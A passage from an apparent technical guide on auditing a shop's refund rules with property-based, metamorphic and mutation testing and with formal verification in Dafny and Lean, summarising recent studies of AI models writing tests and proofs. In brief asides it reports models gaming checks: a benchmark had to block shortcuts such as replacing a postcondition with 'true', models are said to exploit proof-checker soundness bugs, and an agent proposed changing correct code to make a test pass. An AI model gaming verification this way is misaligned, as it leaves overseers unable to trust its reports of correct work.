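Hand-picked cases work well for R1 to R3, because each depends on one item and one date. R4 depends on everything in the order and everything the customer has already returned, which makes too many combinations to list. For rules like this, a tester can use property-based testing. The tester writes a property, which is a statement that should hold for every valid input, and a program generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For example, refunds should never exceed the price paid, and a customer who returns two items should get the same total whether the items are returned together or separately.

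The second property follows from R4 only if the shop charges shipping once per order. The examples below assume that management has confirmed this reading. They also assume that customers return ordinary items within 30 days, so they get the full price back under R1.

### The split return

In an earlier example, a customer bought three $40 items with free shipping and returned two. Deducting shipping once gives a refund of $80 − $8 = $72. The program below calculates the total refund from the prices in an order and a list of returns.

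```python
def total_refund(order, returns):
    free = sum(order) >= 100
    left, total = sum(order), 0
    for items in returns:
        left -= sum(items)
        total += sum(items)
        if free and left < 100:
            total -= 8
    return total
```

The code correctly refunds $72 when the two items are returned together, but when they are returned separately, it deducts shipping both times and refunds only $64 ($32 for each item). No test with a single return would reveal the error.

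A property-based test can look for it without anyone working out $72 first. This one uses Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

price = st.integers(min_value=10, max_value=200)

@given(kept=st.lists(price, max_size=3),
       returned=st.lists(price, min_size=2, max_size=4))
def test_splitting_a_return_changes_nothing(kept, returned):
    order = kept + returned
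    together = total_refund(order, [returned])
    one_by_one = total_refund(order, [[p] for p in returned])
    assert together == one_by_one
```

The last line states the property. The generator describes the inputs, which here are orders with up to three items the customer keeps and two to four they return, each priced from $10 to $200. Hypothesis draws an order and runs the test on it, repeating this 100 times by default unless it finds a counterexample, which is an input for which the property fails.

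The first counterexample is often messy. It might be an order of four items at $23, $137, $61 and $14, where the customer returns all but the first. Hypothesis then shrinks it by trying fewer items and lower prices, keeping each change that still makes the test fail. It could end with an order of two items at $10 and $90, where the customer gets back $92 for returning both together and $84 for returning them separately. A developer can check that case by hand, and the order total of exactly $100 is a hint to look at the free-shipping rule.

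*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of property-based testing, in which the tester wants to know whether a property *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds for every input *x* that the program *f* is supposed to accept. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test samples them. A pass shows that the property held for the sampled inputs, but doesn't prove that it holds for every input.

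### Generators that miss the error

A poor generator can make a good property useless. If every price in the test above were $100 or more, the order would stay at or above $100 until the last item came back. The program would deduct shipping only once, and the test would pass however long it ran. The same would happen if the tester told Hypothesis to discard any order that falls below $100.

The lower limit of $10 also excludes cases where the refund is negative. Suppose a customer buys a $98 jacket and $5 socks, with free shipping, and returns the socks. The order drops to $98, so the program deducts $8 from the $5 refund, leaving −$3. A test that refunds are never negative would find this case if the generator included items under $10. R4 doesn't settle whether the customer owes the shop $3, so the auditor should ask management.

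As a precaution, testers can measure what the generator produces. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a library that by default draws 10,000 inputs from a generator, checks that each is valid, and calculates statistics chosen by the tester. For R4, a useful statistic would be the share of orders that ship free and then drop below $100 over several returns. Keles used the library with AI agents, which wrote and tuned many of the generators, and found 349 bugs in 14 open-source systems. But an agent told to improve a statistic could do so without getting better at finding bugs, which Keles considers an open problem.

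### Sequences of actions

The shop's real program would store orders in a database and update them after each event. A tester can have the library generate the events too, in any sequence that makes sense, such as placing an order, returning an item or letting ten days pass. After each event, the test checks a property, for example that the shop has deducted no more than $8 from any order. If the check fails, the library shortens the sequence, which for the program above should leave an order followed by two returns.

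Errors can depend on a history that a person writing tests wouldn't think of. In the photo-sharing application mentioned earlier, following a public account was supposed to take effect immediately. Shukla and colleagues found the fault with a test that first put two accounts into one of six situations. The first account had never followed the second, already followed it, had unfollowed it, had a follow request declined, had a request pending from when the second account was private, or had been blocked and then unblocked. Only the pending request caused a failure. A hand-written test would probably have used two new accounts and passed.

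Events can also overlap. The same researchers' agent tested a code-sharing application by having several users save changes to one project at the same time. With just two users, the application reported both changes as saved but kept only one. A shop could have a similar problem if two clerks process returns for one order at once and both programs read the order's old value.

### How many planted bugs models find

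Choosing good properties is the hard part of this method for people, and models can now do much of it. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do it on 100 problems, using 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and chosen so that random inputs would rarely trigger them. An agent had to read the documentation, work out what should always be true, and write Hypothesis tests. It got credit for a bug if one of its tests failed on the faulty library and passed once the researchers removed that bug.

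Models given instructions for property-based testing found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When the prompt asked only for a test that fails, Opus 4.8 found 39.3%, because it tended to stop after exposing one bug. Nearly all the improvement came from telling it to use Hypothesis and to cover the whole documented specification. Listing useful kinds of property added almost nothing for Opus 4.8, though it helped some weaker models. An auditor should therefore ask for tests of every rule rather than just for a test that fails.

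Bugs that involved several function calls were the hardest to find. Opus 4.8 found 88% of bugs that depended on one condition, 83% of those that needed several conditions at once, and 76% of those that spanned several calls, as the split return does. Jing and colleagues also examined a sample of failures across models. In 31%, the test discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31%, the generator's range was too narrow.

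Scores have risen a little since. Shukla and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 found 85% of the bugs with one method and 88% with another. They noticed that the benchmark's documentation sometimes revealed the planted bugs, so they wrote new documentation for every problem. Those leaks don't explain the higher scores, but the agents also worked with different tools and instructions, so the results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

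These conditions were favourable for a model because the documentation described the correct behaviour and the researchers had confirmed that a property could expose each bug. An incomplete business rule, such as a refund policy that doesn't cover day 61, is a worse starting point.

### Starting from the code or from the specification

An agent can take its properties from the code, from a specification or from both. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) started from the code. Their agent inferred properties from the code, comments and documentation of Python packages, tested them and reported the failures it considered genuine. It produced 984 reports on 100 packages. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged 56% valid. One bug was in NumPy, a popular numerical library, where a function that should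 never return a negative number sometimes did.

Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested whether the date was always a Sunday and found years in which it wasn't. The researchers reported this as a bug, but the maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended and came from a difference between calendars. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. In an audit, it is more dangerous to miss a real mistake, which can happen when a program misreads a rule consistently, because properties taken from its code will all hold.

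Shukla and colleagues designed Spec-Driven PBT to avoid this. The agent first reads only the specification and lists, in ordinary language, properties the application should have. Then it opens the code and looks for inputs and sequences of actions that might break those properties. It may revise or add properties at this stage, but it may not use the code to decide what is correct. It turns the most promising properties into Hypothesis tests, runs them, discards failures caused by faulty tests and reports the rest. Showing the agent the code only after it has listed properties serves the same purpose as hiding the code from the testers in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment. A rule owner can also check the list without reading any code.

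The researchers compared the specification-first agent with a version of Maaz and colleagues' method on 25 ViBench applications, which AI agents had built from written requirements. Both methods used Claude Opus 5, but only the specification-first agent saw the requirements.

| | Specification first | Code first |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Tests that exposed a candidate bug | 34% | 13% |
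| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Candidate bugs found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |

Both methods found another 70, for a total of 169. The difference between 126 and 113 is not statistically significant, and the code-first method found slightly more in two repeat runs. The specification-first agent found more per test on every application, but the two prompts also differed in other ways, so the specification may not fully explain this.

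The methods found different kinds of bug. Of the 56 bugs that only the specification-first method found, 34 involved wrong logic or wrongly maintained records, compared with 13 of the 43 that only the code-first method found. Almost half of those 43 were failures to handle bad input, such as a shopping cart that crashed when the quantity was malformed. An audit of business rules is mainly concerned with errors in logic and records. But the code-first agent also found an application that sometimes stored a different username from the one the user had typed, which locked the user out. No requirement mentioned how to store usernames, so a tester had to read the code to think of checking this.

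An earlier experiment suggests that properties written from the requirements alone miss some bugs. One agent had to finish its list of properties before seeing the code, and another wrote its list from the code without the requirements. The first found 78 candidate bugs and the second found 117, but only 37 were in both sets. Spec-Driven PBT therefore lets the agent add properties after reading the code.

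All these counts depend heavily on a model's judgement. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in the 25 applications, so Claude Opus 5, which wrote the tests, also decided which failures were real bugs and which were duplicates. It was not told which method had produced each test. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the 169 bugs by hand and considered all of them genuine, though they were unsure whether four mattered in practice.

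### A fix that would have broken a correct rule

One bug that both methods found shows why the source of a property matters even after a test has failed. A chat application's requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove another member unless that person's highest role outranked their own, so two members of equal rank could remove each other. The application contained this rule twice, once to decide whether to show the "kick" button and once to decide whether to carry out the removal.

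The copies disagreed about equal ranks. The application hid the button but still removed the member if it received a request to do so. The code-first agent had tested only whether the two copies agreed, so its test failed without showing which was wrong. It proposed changing the removal code to match the button. The test would then have passed, but the application would have refused removals that the requirements allowed. The specification-first agent had tested the removal code against the requirements, so it identified the button as the error and proposed fixing it.

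The same could happen at the shop if its website shows customers an estimated refund and a separate program pays the actual one. A test that compares the two amounts can show that they differ, but someone has to consult R4 before changing either.

### Bugs in compilers, databases and other large programs

Most research on AI-written property tests has used Python libraries, which are easy to call from a test. Naziri and colleagues tried Maaz and colleagues' agent, now running on Claude Opus 5, on ten programs from five domains: deep-learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and engines that run language models. They reported 180 bugs to the maintainers, who had confirmed 109 and rejected 3 by the time of writing. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, leaving 65 new ones, of which the maintainers have fixed 23.

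Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or unhandled errors. In the other 156 cases the program ran but gave a wrong result, which fuzz testing like that used on the Linux programs earlier would not detect. For example, according to a job scheduler's manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day, starting on Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line program that worked out the run times from the manual and compared them with the scheduler's own list, which wrongly included midnight on a Monday. The agent had effectively audited a program against a written rule, and it took the property from documentation in 78% of its tests.

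The low rejection rate doesn't show that the agent's raw output was reliable, because a model filtered the failures before the researchers read them, and the researchers reproduced each bug before reporting it. In a random sample of 30 unfiltered failures from a related run, they judged only 9 to be real. Many of the others came from wrong expectations, including some about behaviour that the documentation left open. In an audit of business rules, a failure involving unspecified behaviour may be a question for the rule owner.

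Auditors should keep the agent's reports as well as its tests. In one case, the agent reported a fault in a PyTorch function, but the final version of its test no longer generated the inputs that triggered the fault. Anyone who reran only the test would have seen it pass.

### Comparing similar cases

The split-return property compares two runs of the program, so nobody needs to know the right refund for either. A property that links the outputs of related runs is called a metamorphic relation. Such relations are useful when correct answers are hard to determine. According to *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024), working out one person's correct tax requires accounting, legal and ethical expertise, so doing this for thousands of test cases is impractical. It is much easier to be sure that a blind taxpayer should owe no more than an otherwise identical sighted taxpayer.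 In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari (2022) worked with legal and tax experts to write relations like this for US tax software, based on the legal doctrine that similar cases should have similar outcomes.

*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes Synedrion, a group of AI agents that writes tax software and tests it with metamorphic relations. One agent turns the tax rules into structured data, others write and review the code, and another looks for cases that violate the relations and sends them back for repair.

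Their simplest relation is that a person with a higher income should owe at least as much tax. Many wrong programs satisfy it. In their example, a single taxpayer pays 10% on income up to $11,600 and 12% on income from there to $47,150. Someone with $20,000 owes $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A program that charges a flat 12% gives $2,400, but it passes the test because the tax still rises with income.

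Synedrion therefore also compares rates of change. For another year's rules, in which the rate rises from 12% to 22% at $40,525, it might choose three incomes: *a* = $35,000, *b* = $40,525 and *c* = $48,000. If *F* is the tax the program calculates, the test computes two rates:

- *R*₁ = (*F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*)) / (*b* − *a*)
- *R*₂ = (*F*(*c*) − *F*(*a*)) / (*c* − *a*)

*R*₁ should be 0.12. *R*₂ covers some income taxed at 22%, so it should be about 0.178. The test passes if *R*₂ is greater than *R*₁. If the code wrongly applies a flat tax, the two are equal and the test fails.

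Even this relation misses many errors. A program that doubled every tax rate would pass, because *R*₂ would still be greater than *R*₁. Relations can also contain mistakes. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues give a general formula that they say rejects flat taxes, but it only requires two rates to differ by less than 0.12. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal, so the formula accepts it.

The tests seemed to improve the software. On the hardest of six tax tasks, which dealt with retirement payments, the worst of ten programs generated with GPT-4o passed 72% of the test cases when Synedrion ran without metamorphic testing, 83% with simple comparisons and 88% with rates of change. The full version used about four times as much text as code generation alone. The models are now old, and the researchers wrote the reference program that supplied the correct answers. They also didn't try an agent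 that wrote ordinary tests, so the study doesn't show that metamorphic relations work better than those.

The split-return property has the same weakness as the income relation. If a program never deducts shipping, it refunds $80 whether the items come back together or separately, so it passes the test. The tester still needs at least one case with a known answer, such as the $72 refund.

### Planting mistakes to see whether the tests notice

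A tester can measure weaknesses in the tests by making small, deliberate changes to the program, called mutations, and seeing which ones make a test fail. The mutation score is the share of mutations that the tests catch. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, uses mutations that each break some part of the specification. It avoids the more common measure, how much of the code the tests run, because running more code doesn't always find more bugs.

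Suppose the shop has corrected `total_refund` so that it deducts shipping only once per order. The auditor tries five mutations against three checks. The first check is the split-return property, and the second is the $72 case, with both items returned together. The third is a pair of cases at the boundary. A $40 return from a $140 order should refund $40 because exactly $100 remains, and a $40 return from a $100 order should refund $32.

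| Mutation | Split-return property | $72 case | Boundary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct shipping at every return | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Never deduct shipping | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Deduct $10 instead of $8 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Deduct when exactly $100 remains | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Treat a $100 order as not shipping free | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The three checks together catch all five mutations. The split-return property catches only one, but the other two checks miss it. If a mutation had survived, the auditor would have known which part of R4 needed another test.

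Studies of larger programs likewise suggest using both kinds of test. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, cites Ravi and Coblenz's study of 40 Python projects, in which ordinary tests caught 1,365 mutations and property tests caught 467. There were far fewer property tests, but each was about 50 times as effective as an ordinary test. Only about 15% of the mutations were caught by both kinds. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) reports that the benefit of properties varied greatly with the code. Generated properties caught mutations in 328 classes (units of a program) in one collection, but in only 21 of the 831 classes in another.

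Canedo's own results were worse. He wrote 12 sets of property tests for an air traffic control simulator and tried them on 366 mutations in four of its modules. They caught only three that his ordinary tests had missed. Several properties took their expected values from the code they were testing. One checked the width of the oval that an aircraft flies while it waits to land, and allowed an error of 6%. A mutation lowered the aircraft's speed and made the oval 24% too narrow, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function and the same wrong speed.

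When Canedo based the expected width on published flight procedures instead, the test caught 8 more of the 46 mutations in that module. His analysis also showed that another check was missing, and writing it exposed two real defects. These results all come from one person's work on one system, but it is easy to make the mistake of taking expected values from the program being tested. A test of R4 might calculate the expected refund as `80 - shop.SHIPPING_FEE`, using the program's own setting. If someone changes the fee to $10 by mistake, the actual and expected refunds both become $70, and the test passes. The test should use the $8 fee from the written policy.

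A high mutation score doesn't show that the tests check for the right rule. Changing `days < 30` to `days <= 30` would correct the code, but it would also make the earlier test for store credit on day 30 fail, so the correction would count as a caught mutation.

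## Proving that the code meets a formal statement of the rule

Formal verification covers every permitted order, whereas a property-based test may try thousands and still miss the one that the program gets wrong. Someone first writes the rule as a formal specification. A tool called a verifier then examines the code without running it and tries to prove that the result always meets the specification.

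Many verifiers pass the logic to a solver such as Z3, which checks whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. The SAT solver that Vernie and Grabmair used on EU law works only with true and false values. Z3 also handles numbers, so it can check formulas that involve days and prices.

### Checking a decision table

A solver can find mistakes in the rules before there is any code to prove. Suppose an analyst writes R1 to R3 as a decision table, in which each row gives some conditions and an outcome:

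| Row | Days since delivery | On sale | Faulty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | days < 30 | No | Either | Full price in money |
| 2 | 30 < days ≤ 60 | No | Either | 80% as store credit |
| 3 | Any | Yes | No | Refused |

To look for gaps, the auditor uses the solver to find a case that matches no row. It might return a full-price item on day 30, which is neither less than nor more than 30. The auditor excludes that case and repeats the search until no cases are left. The gap at day 30 is the analyst's mistake, but the table's two other gaps, full-price items after day 60 and faulty sale items, come from questions the policy leaves open.

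An overlap is a case that matches two rows with different outcomes. If the analyst closes the gap by writing `days <= 30` in row 1 and `30 <= days` in row 2, a customer who returns a $50 pair of shoes on day 30 is owed both $50 in money and $40 in store credit. Leaving the "on sale" condition out of row 1 would also create an overlap, because a sale item returned on day 10 would match rows 1 and 3.

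*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) treats each row of a decision table as a box in a space with one dimension per input. Rows overlap where their boxes intersect, and the table has a gap wherever no box covers the space. The paper tests its algorithms for finding overlaps and gaps on large tables derived from credit-lending data.

A table can pass both checks and still be wrong. If row 1 has `days < 30` and row 2 has `30 <= days <= 60`, every day up to 60 has exactly one outcome, but day 30 has the wrong one. A table copied from the refund function shown earlier would have this fault.

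The auditor must also specify in the solver whether `days` can be a fraction. If the shop's program stores exact times, rows for "up to 30" and "31 or more" don't cover a return made 30 and a half days after delivery. The solver finds that gap only if fractions are allowed.

### A formal version of R4

R4 needs a formula because each refund depends on earlier ones. Let *T* be the order total, *S* the set of items returned so far, and *p*(*S*) the sum of their prices. As before, the items are ordinary ones returned within 30 days, and the shop deducts shipping at most once. For an order of at least $100, the cumulative refund is:

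- *C*(*S*) = *p*(*S*) − 8 if *T* − *p*(*S*) < 100
- *C*(*S*) = *p*(*S*) otherwise

Each new refund is the increase in *C*. For the order of three $40 items, this gives:

| Return | Value left in the order | Cumulative refund | New refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | $80 | $32 | $32 |
| Second item | $40 | $72 | $40 |
| Third item | $0 | $112 | $40 |

The last row shows that a customer who sends everything back still loses $8. R4's wording seems to require this, but management may not have thought about it. The formula also gives a refund of −$3 for the earlier customer who returned $5 socks from a $103 order. If the auditor adds a condition that refunds are never negative, no program can satisfy both the formula and the condition until management settles that case.

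Here is a program for one return, written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It has the same fault as the earlier `total_refund` program.

```dafny
function C(T: int, returned: int): int {
  if T >= 100 && T - returned < 100 then returned - 8 else returned
}

method NewRefund(T: int, before: int, now: int) returns (refund: int)
  requires 0 <= before && 0 < now && before + now <= T
  ensures refund == C(T, before + now) - C(T, before)
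{
  refund := now;
  if T >= 100 && T - before - now < 100 {
    refund := refund - 8;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy before the method runs. The customer has already returned items worth `before` and is now returning items worth `now`. Together, the two amounts can't exceed the order total. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, under which the new refund must equal the increase in the cumulative refund.

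### How the verifier finds the fault

As Microsoft's *Dafny* explains, the verifier runs as part of the compiler, so a programmer sees failed proofs in much the same way as ordinary type errors. It turns the code and specification into formulas, known as verification conditions. One way to picture this is to follow each path through the method. On the path that deducts $8, the verifier needs to know whether any values satisfy all of these statements:

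- 0 ≤ before, 0 < now and before + now ≤ *T* (the precondition)
- *T* ≥ 100 and *T* − before − now < 100 (the conditions for taking this path)
- refund = now − 8 (what the code does)
- refund ≠ *C*(*T*, before + now) − *C*(*T*, before) (the postcondition fails)

If no values satisfy them all, the code is correct on this path. For the faulty method, the values *T* = 120, before = 40 and now = 40 satisfy them all. With these values, the method pays $32 for the second item, but the postcondition requires $40. The two amounts are equal only if *C*(*T*, before) = before, which means the shop hasn't yet deducted anything.

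The corrected program deducts shipping only when the current return takes the order below $100:

```dafny
  if T - before >= 100 && T - before - now < 100 {
```

The solver now finds no counterexample on either path. The proof covers every order total and every pair of amounts that the precondition allows, including an order of exactly $100.

The verifier can't check each possible number of loop repetitions separately, so the programmer or model supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. For `total_refund`, which loops over a list of returns, the invariant is that `total` equals the cumulative refund for everything returned so far. In the faulty version, `total` is correctly $32 after the first item. The next pass makes it 32 + 40 − 8 = $64, but the invariant requires $72, so the proof fails there.

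A solver cannot prove some verification conditions. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a number is not prime. The program produced 15 verification conditions, and automatic tools proved 14. The remaining condition was that a number greater than 1 is prime if it has no divisor from 2 up to its square root, and a person or a model had to prove it step by step. Lean, a language for mathematical proofs and programs, is designed for this kind of work.

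A proof can fail even when the code is correct, because the solver ran out of time or the invariant is too weak. A weak invariant can also produce a counterexample that describes a state the program can never reach, so the auditor should run the counterexample as a test before reporting an error.

### What a proof takes for granted

The corrected method is proven right only for inputs that satisfy its precondition. Suppose the shop records a voucher as an item priced at −$20, and a clerk enters it as a return. The precondition requires a positive amount, so the proof doesn't cover this case. Dafny checks the precondition wherever verified code calls the method, but a website written in another language could pass in values that violate it. The program has to reject those values before they reach the method.

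Proofs can also rely on simplified arithmetic. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) translates Rust programs into Lean and treats the approximate decimal numbers that computers use as exact. In exact arithmetic, 80% of $39.99 is $31.992, and a proof about this number doesn't establish whether the customer gets $31.99 or $32.00. Some proofs show only that the answer is right if the program finishes, so a refund program that never finished would meet the specification.

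Verified code also runs on software that nobody has verified. AI agents wrote *lean-zip*, a file-compression library, in Lean and proved properties of its code. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tried to break the library with about 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on. It also found a way to crash the part of the library that reads archives, which nobody had proved anything about.

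The proof checker may have bugs too, and models can exploit them. In July 2026, someone published an invalid Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, is false. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's core checker and an independent one, Nanoda, both accepted it. Lean released a fix three days later (Lean, 2026). Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

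In another case, Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function returned an empty string for an extreme input, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, and the list for this one showed that it relied on the compiler. An auditor should ask for that list with any proof a model supplies.

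### An audit tool that proved a false statement

A verifier may also prove something about a program other than the one that runs. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 174 Python programs for controlling a steel mill, which thins a hot slab by rolling it several times. Their audit tool translated each program into formulas for Z3. One rule required the program to thin a thicker slab by at least as much as a thinner one, other things being equal. At first, the tool reported that it had proved this rule for 63 programs, including the best-performing one.

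The proofs were invalid. The translator handled ordinary arithmetic but not some operations on lists of numbers. When a program used one of these operations to change a variable, the translator kept the old value. In its translation of the best program, the mill always thinned the slab by 0 mm, and a constant reduction satisfies the rule. The program actually thinned a 7.00 mm slab by 2.0 mm and a 7.05 mm slab by only 0.7 mm. The tool's 207 test inputs did not reveal this either.

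The researchers found the error when they ran the tool on all 174 programs. The corrected translator marks any value it can't follow as unknown, and it no longer reports a proof of this rule for any program. A separate mistake had made the tool compare a formula with itself, so it reported a meaningless proof of another rule for all 174 programs. With the correct formula, the tool proved that rule for only 98.

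The same fault could appear in an audit of a refund program:

```python
amount = item.price_paid
amount = look_up_refund(item, days)
return amount
```

If the translator can't follow `look_up_refund` and keeps the value from the first line, it will prove that the refund never exceeds the price paid. It will do so even if `look_up_refund` returns $500 for every item.

Auditors can test a translator in two ways. They can run the same inputs through the original program and the translated version, as Li and Wang did with their programs' unit tests. They can also give the tool programs that break a rule and see whether it still reports a proof. The mutations described in the previous section would work well for this, especially if some are in code that the translator can't follow.

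### How well models write verified code

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most business software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that proofs are usually 3 to 10 times as long as the code, and large projects often took experts years. AI models have quickly reduced the work involved.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both the code and the proof, a task they call vericoding. The models usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The results from September 2025 are a useful starting point:

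| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Most of these tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and some had specifications too weak to capture the original problem's requirements. Models usually had little trouble writing the code but struggled more with the proof. The researchers also had to block shortcuts, such as replacing the postcondition with `true` or telling the verifier to assume a contradiction, which lets it prove anything. An auditor should likewise keep the specification where the model can't edit it. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) adds that proving each part separately isn't enough, because the complete program must also pass the verifier.

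Feng and colleagues built LeetProof, which drafts a specification from a plain-language problem, then writes the code and loop invariants. It tests each of these on random inputs before attempting a proof, because a test can reject a bad invariant with far less effort than a failed proof can. With GPT-5.2 and a budget of $5 per problem for code and proof, LeetProof fully proved 28 of 50 programming exercises. The same model fully proved 17 when asked to write Lean directly on the same budget.

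LeetProof also wrote programs for another 18 exercises but used up its budget before finishing the proofs. Aristotle, an AI system that specialises in Lean proofs, completed the proofs for all 18. The programs had been correct, which is a good reason not to treat an unfinished proof as an error in the code.

AutoSpec is closer to an audit, because the code already exists and the model only has to prove that the code meets a specification written by a person. The benchmark has 159 Rust programs. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73% of them. It proved 89% of the smaller programs, which averaged 87 lines, and half of the larger ones, which averaged 289. GPT-6 Sol came second with 19%. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier version of Opus 5.5, proved 4%.

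Proofs about loops and recursion (functions that call themselves) took the most work. Unfamiliar tools were another obstacle. When Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a file of general advice about the translation library, with no solutions in it, its total rose from 17 programs to 51. An organisation that wants models to prove its code may therefore gain a lot from writing good notes about its own tools.

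Scores vary greatly with how much of the proof the model is given. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% of another set of proof tasks, at an average cost of $13.65 each, according to Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *SeVerus*, but those tasks came with the lemmas, or smaller theorems, that the final proof needed. SeVerus takes finished Verus projects and removes these lemmas step by step, creating a series of increasingly hard tasks for each target.

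With a budget of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol proved 52 of 60 sampled targets without any of the original lemmas, usually by finding a different proof. Even so, it reliably solved only 35% of all the tasks. The failures were concentrated in the longest series, which contain most of the tasks and come from the proofs with the most supporting lemmas.

Whole projects are harder still. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write the code and proofs for 43 multi-part Lean projects. One example in their paper is a bank ledger in which a new account must have a balance of zero. The best agent proved every specification in 27 projects but none in the hardest. The remaining difficulties included rules that span several parts of a program, and agents sometimes broke proofs in one part by rewriting another.

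Current models should easily be able to prove a method as short as `NewRefund` correct. A complete order system has many parts that must agree on what customers have paid and returned, so it is more like the projects that the agents in Vero failed on.

### Business software with proofs

The largest examples of verified business rules control who may do what. The authorization engine at Amazon Web Services (AWS) determines whether each request to its cloud services is allowed, a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how engineers spent four years building a new version in Dafny, which AWS deployed in 2024. Because the new engine had to make the same decisions as the old one, AWS also checked it against quadrillions of real authorizations. AWS reports that performance improved by 65%.

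AWS used a less laborious approach for Cedar, a language in which companies write their own access rules. Engineers proved properties of a Lean model about a tenth the size of the production code, which is written in Rust. They compare the model with the production code on millions of random inputs, and they release no new version until the model, proofs and tests are up to date, according to the Lean project. The proofs cover only the model, so the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing. A shop could do the same by proving properties of a short model of its refund rules and testing its live program against that model.

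Smaller applications have begun to appear. Midspiral's *LemmaScript* verifies ordinary TypeScript, a language common on websites. One of its examples is a shared task list whose core rules have 123 Dafny lemmas. The web page and the server code both use the verified file, so nobody has to copy the rules by hand. *Formally verified CRUD* describes a web application built in Lean and argues that this is no harder than using a popular web framework, though that is one programmer's experience.

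Models reduce the effort such work requires, but a substantial program still takes time. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the compression library *lean-zip* took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months, directed by a developer who works on Lean itself.

### Databases, simultaneous users and outside services

Many programs in these benchmarks take some values and return an answer, whereas business software also reads from databases, serves many people at once and depends on other companies' systems. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their exercises don't cover programs that run several tasks at once or read and write a lot of data. In the task-list example, the proofs concern the application's core rules, while an outside service stores the data.

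For example, the proof of the refund method assumes that `before` is the total value of everything the customer has already returned. If two clerks process $40 returns from the $120 order at once, both programs may read the order's old value, as described earlier, and receive `before = 0`. The verified method then correctly calculates a refund of $32 each time, but the customer is charged for shipping twice and gets $64 instead of $72.

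The program can prevent this by locking the order's record while it handles a return, so the second clerk's request waits for the first to finish. The locking could also be proved correct, but the proof would need a model of how the database handles simultaneous requests, and that model could be wrong. An easier check is to send overlapping returns to the real system and compare the combined refund with *C*.

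Payments raise a similar problem. The shop's program may ask a payment company to send $32, receive no reply and try again, even though the first payment went through. The method calculated the right amount, but the customer receives $64. The developer can attach a unique number to each refund so that the payment company can recognise a repeated request. This assumes that the payment company's software will ignore the repeat, which the shop has to test.

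## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Suppose a model writes this Dafny method, with a postcondition that keeps the refund between zero and the price paid:

```dafny
method Refund(price: int, days: int) returns (refund: int)
  requires price >= 0 && days >= 1
  ensures 0 <= refund <= price
{
  refund := 0;
}
```

The verifier accepts the method because it meets its specification on every permitted input, yet the method never pays anyone. A method that applied R1 and R2 correctly would meet the same specification, so the proof doesn't distinguish between them. Before relying on a proof, an auditor has to check the statement it proves against the rule.

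*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a published collection of verified programs. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification, which the collection labeled "strong", has a postcondition that requires only that the number isn't negative. A version that always returns 0 therefore passes, even though the right answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462.

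Larger systems have had similar gaps. Silva and colleagues cite a study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that discards repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. A payment system with that gap could refund a customer twice.

### Soundness and completeness

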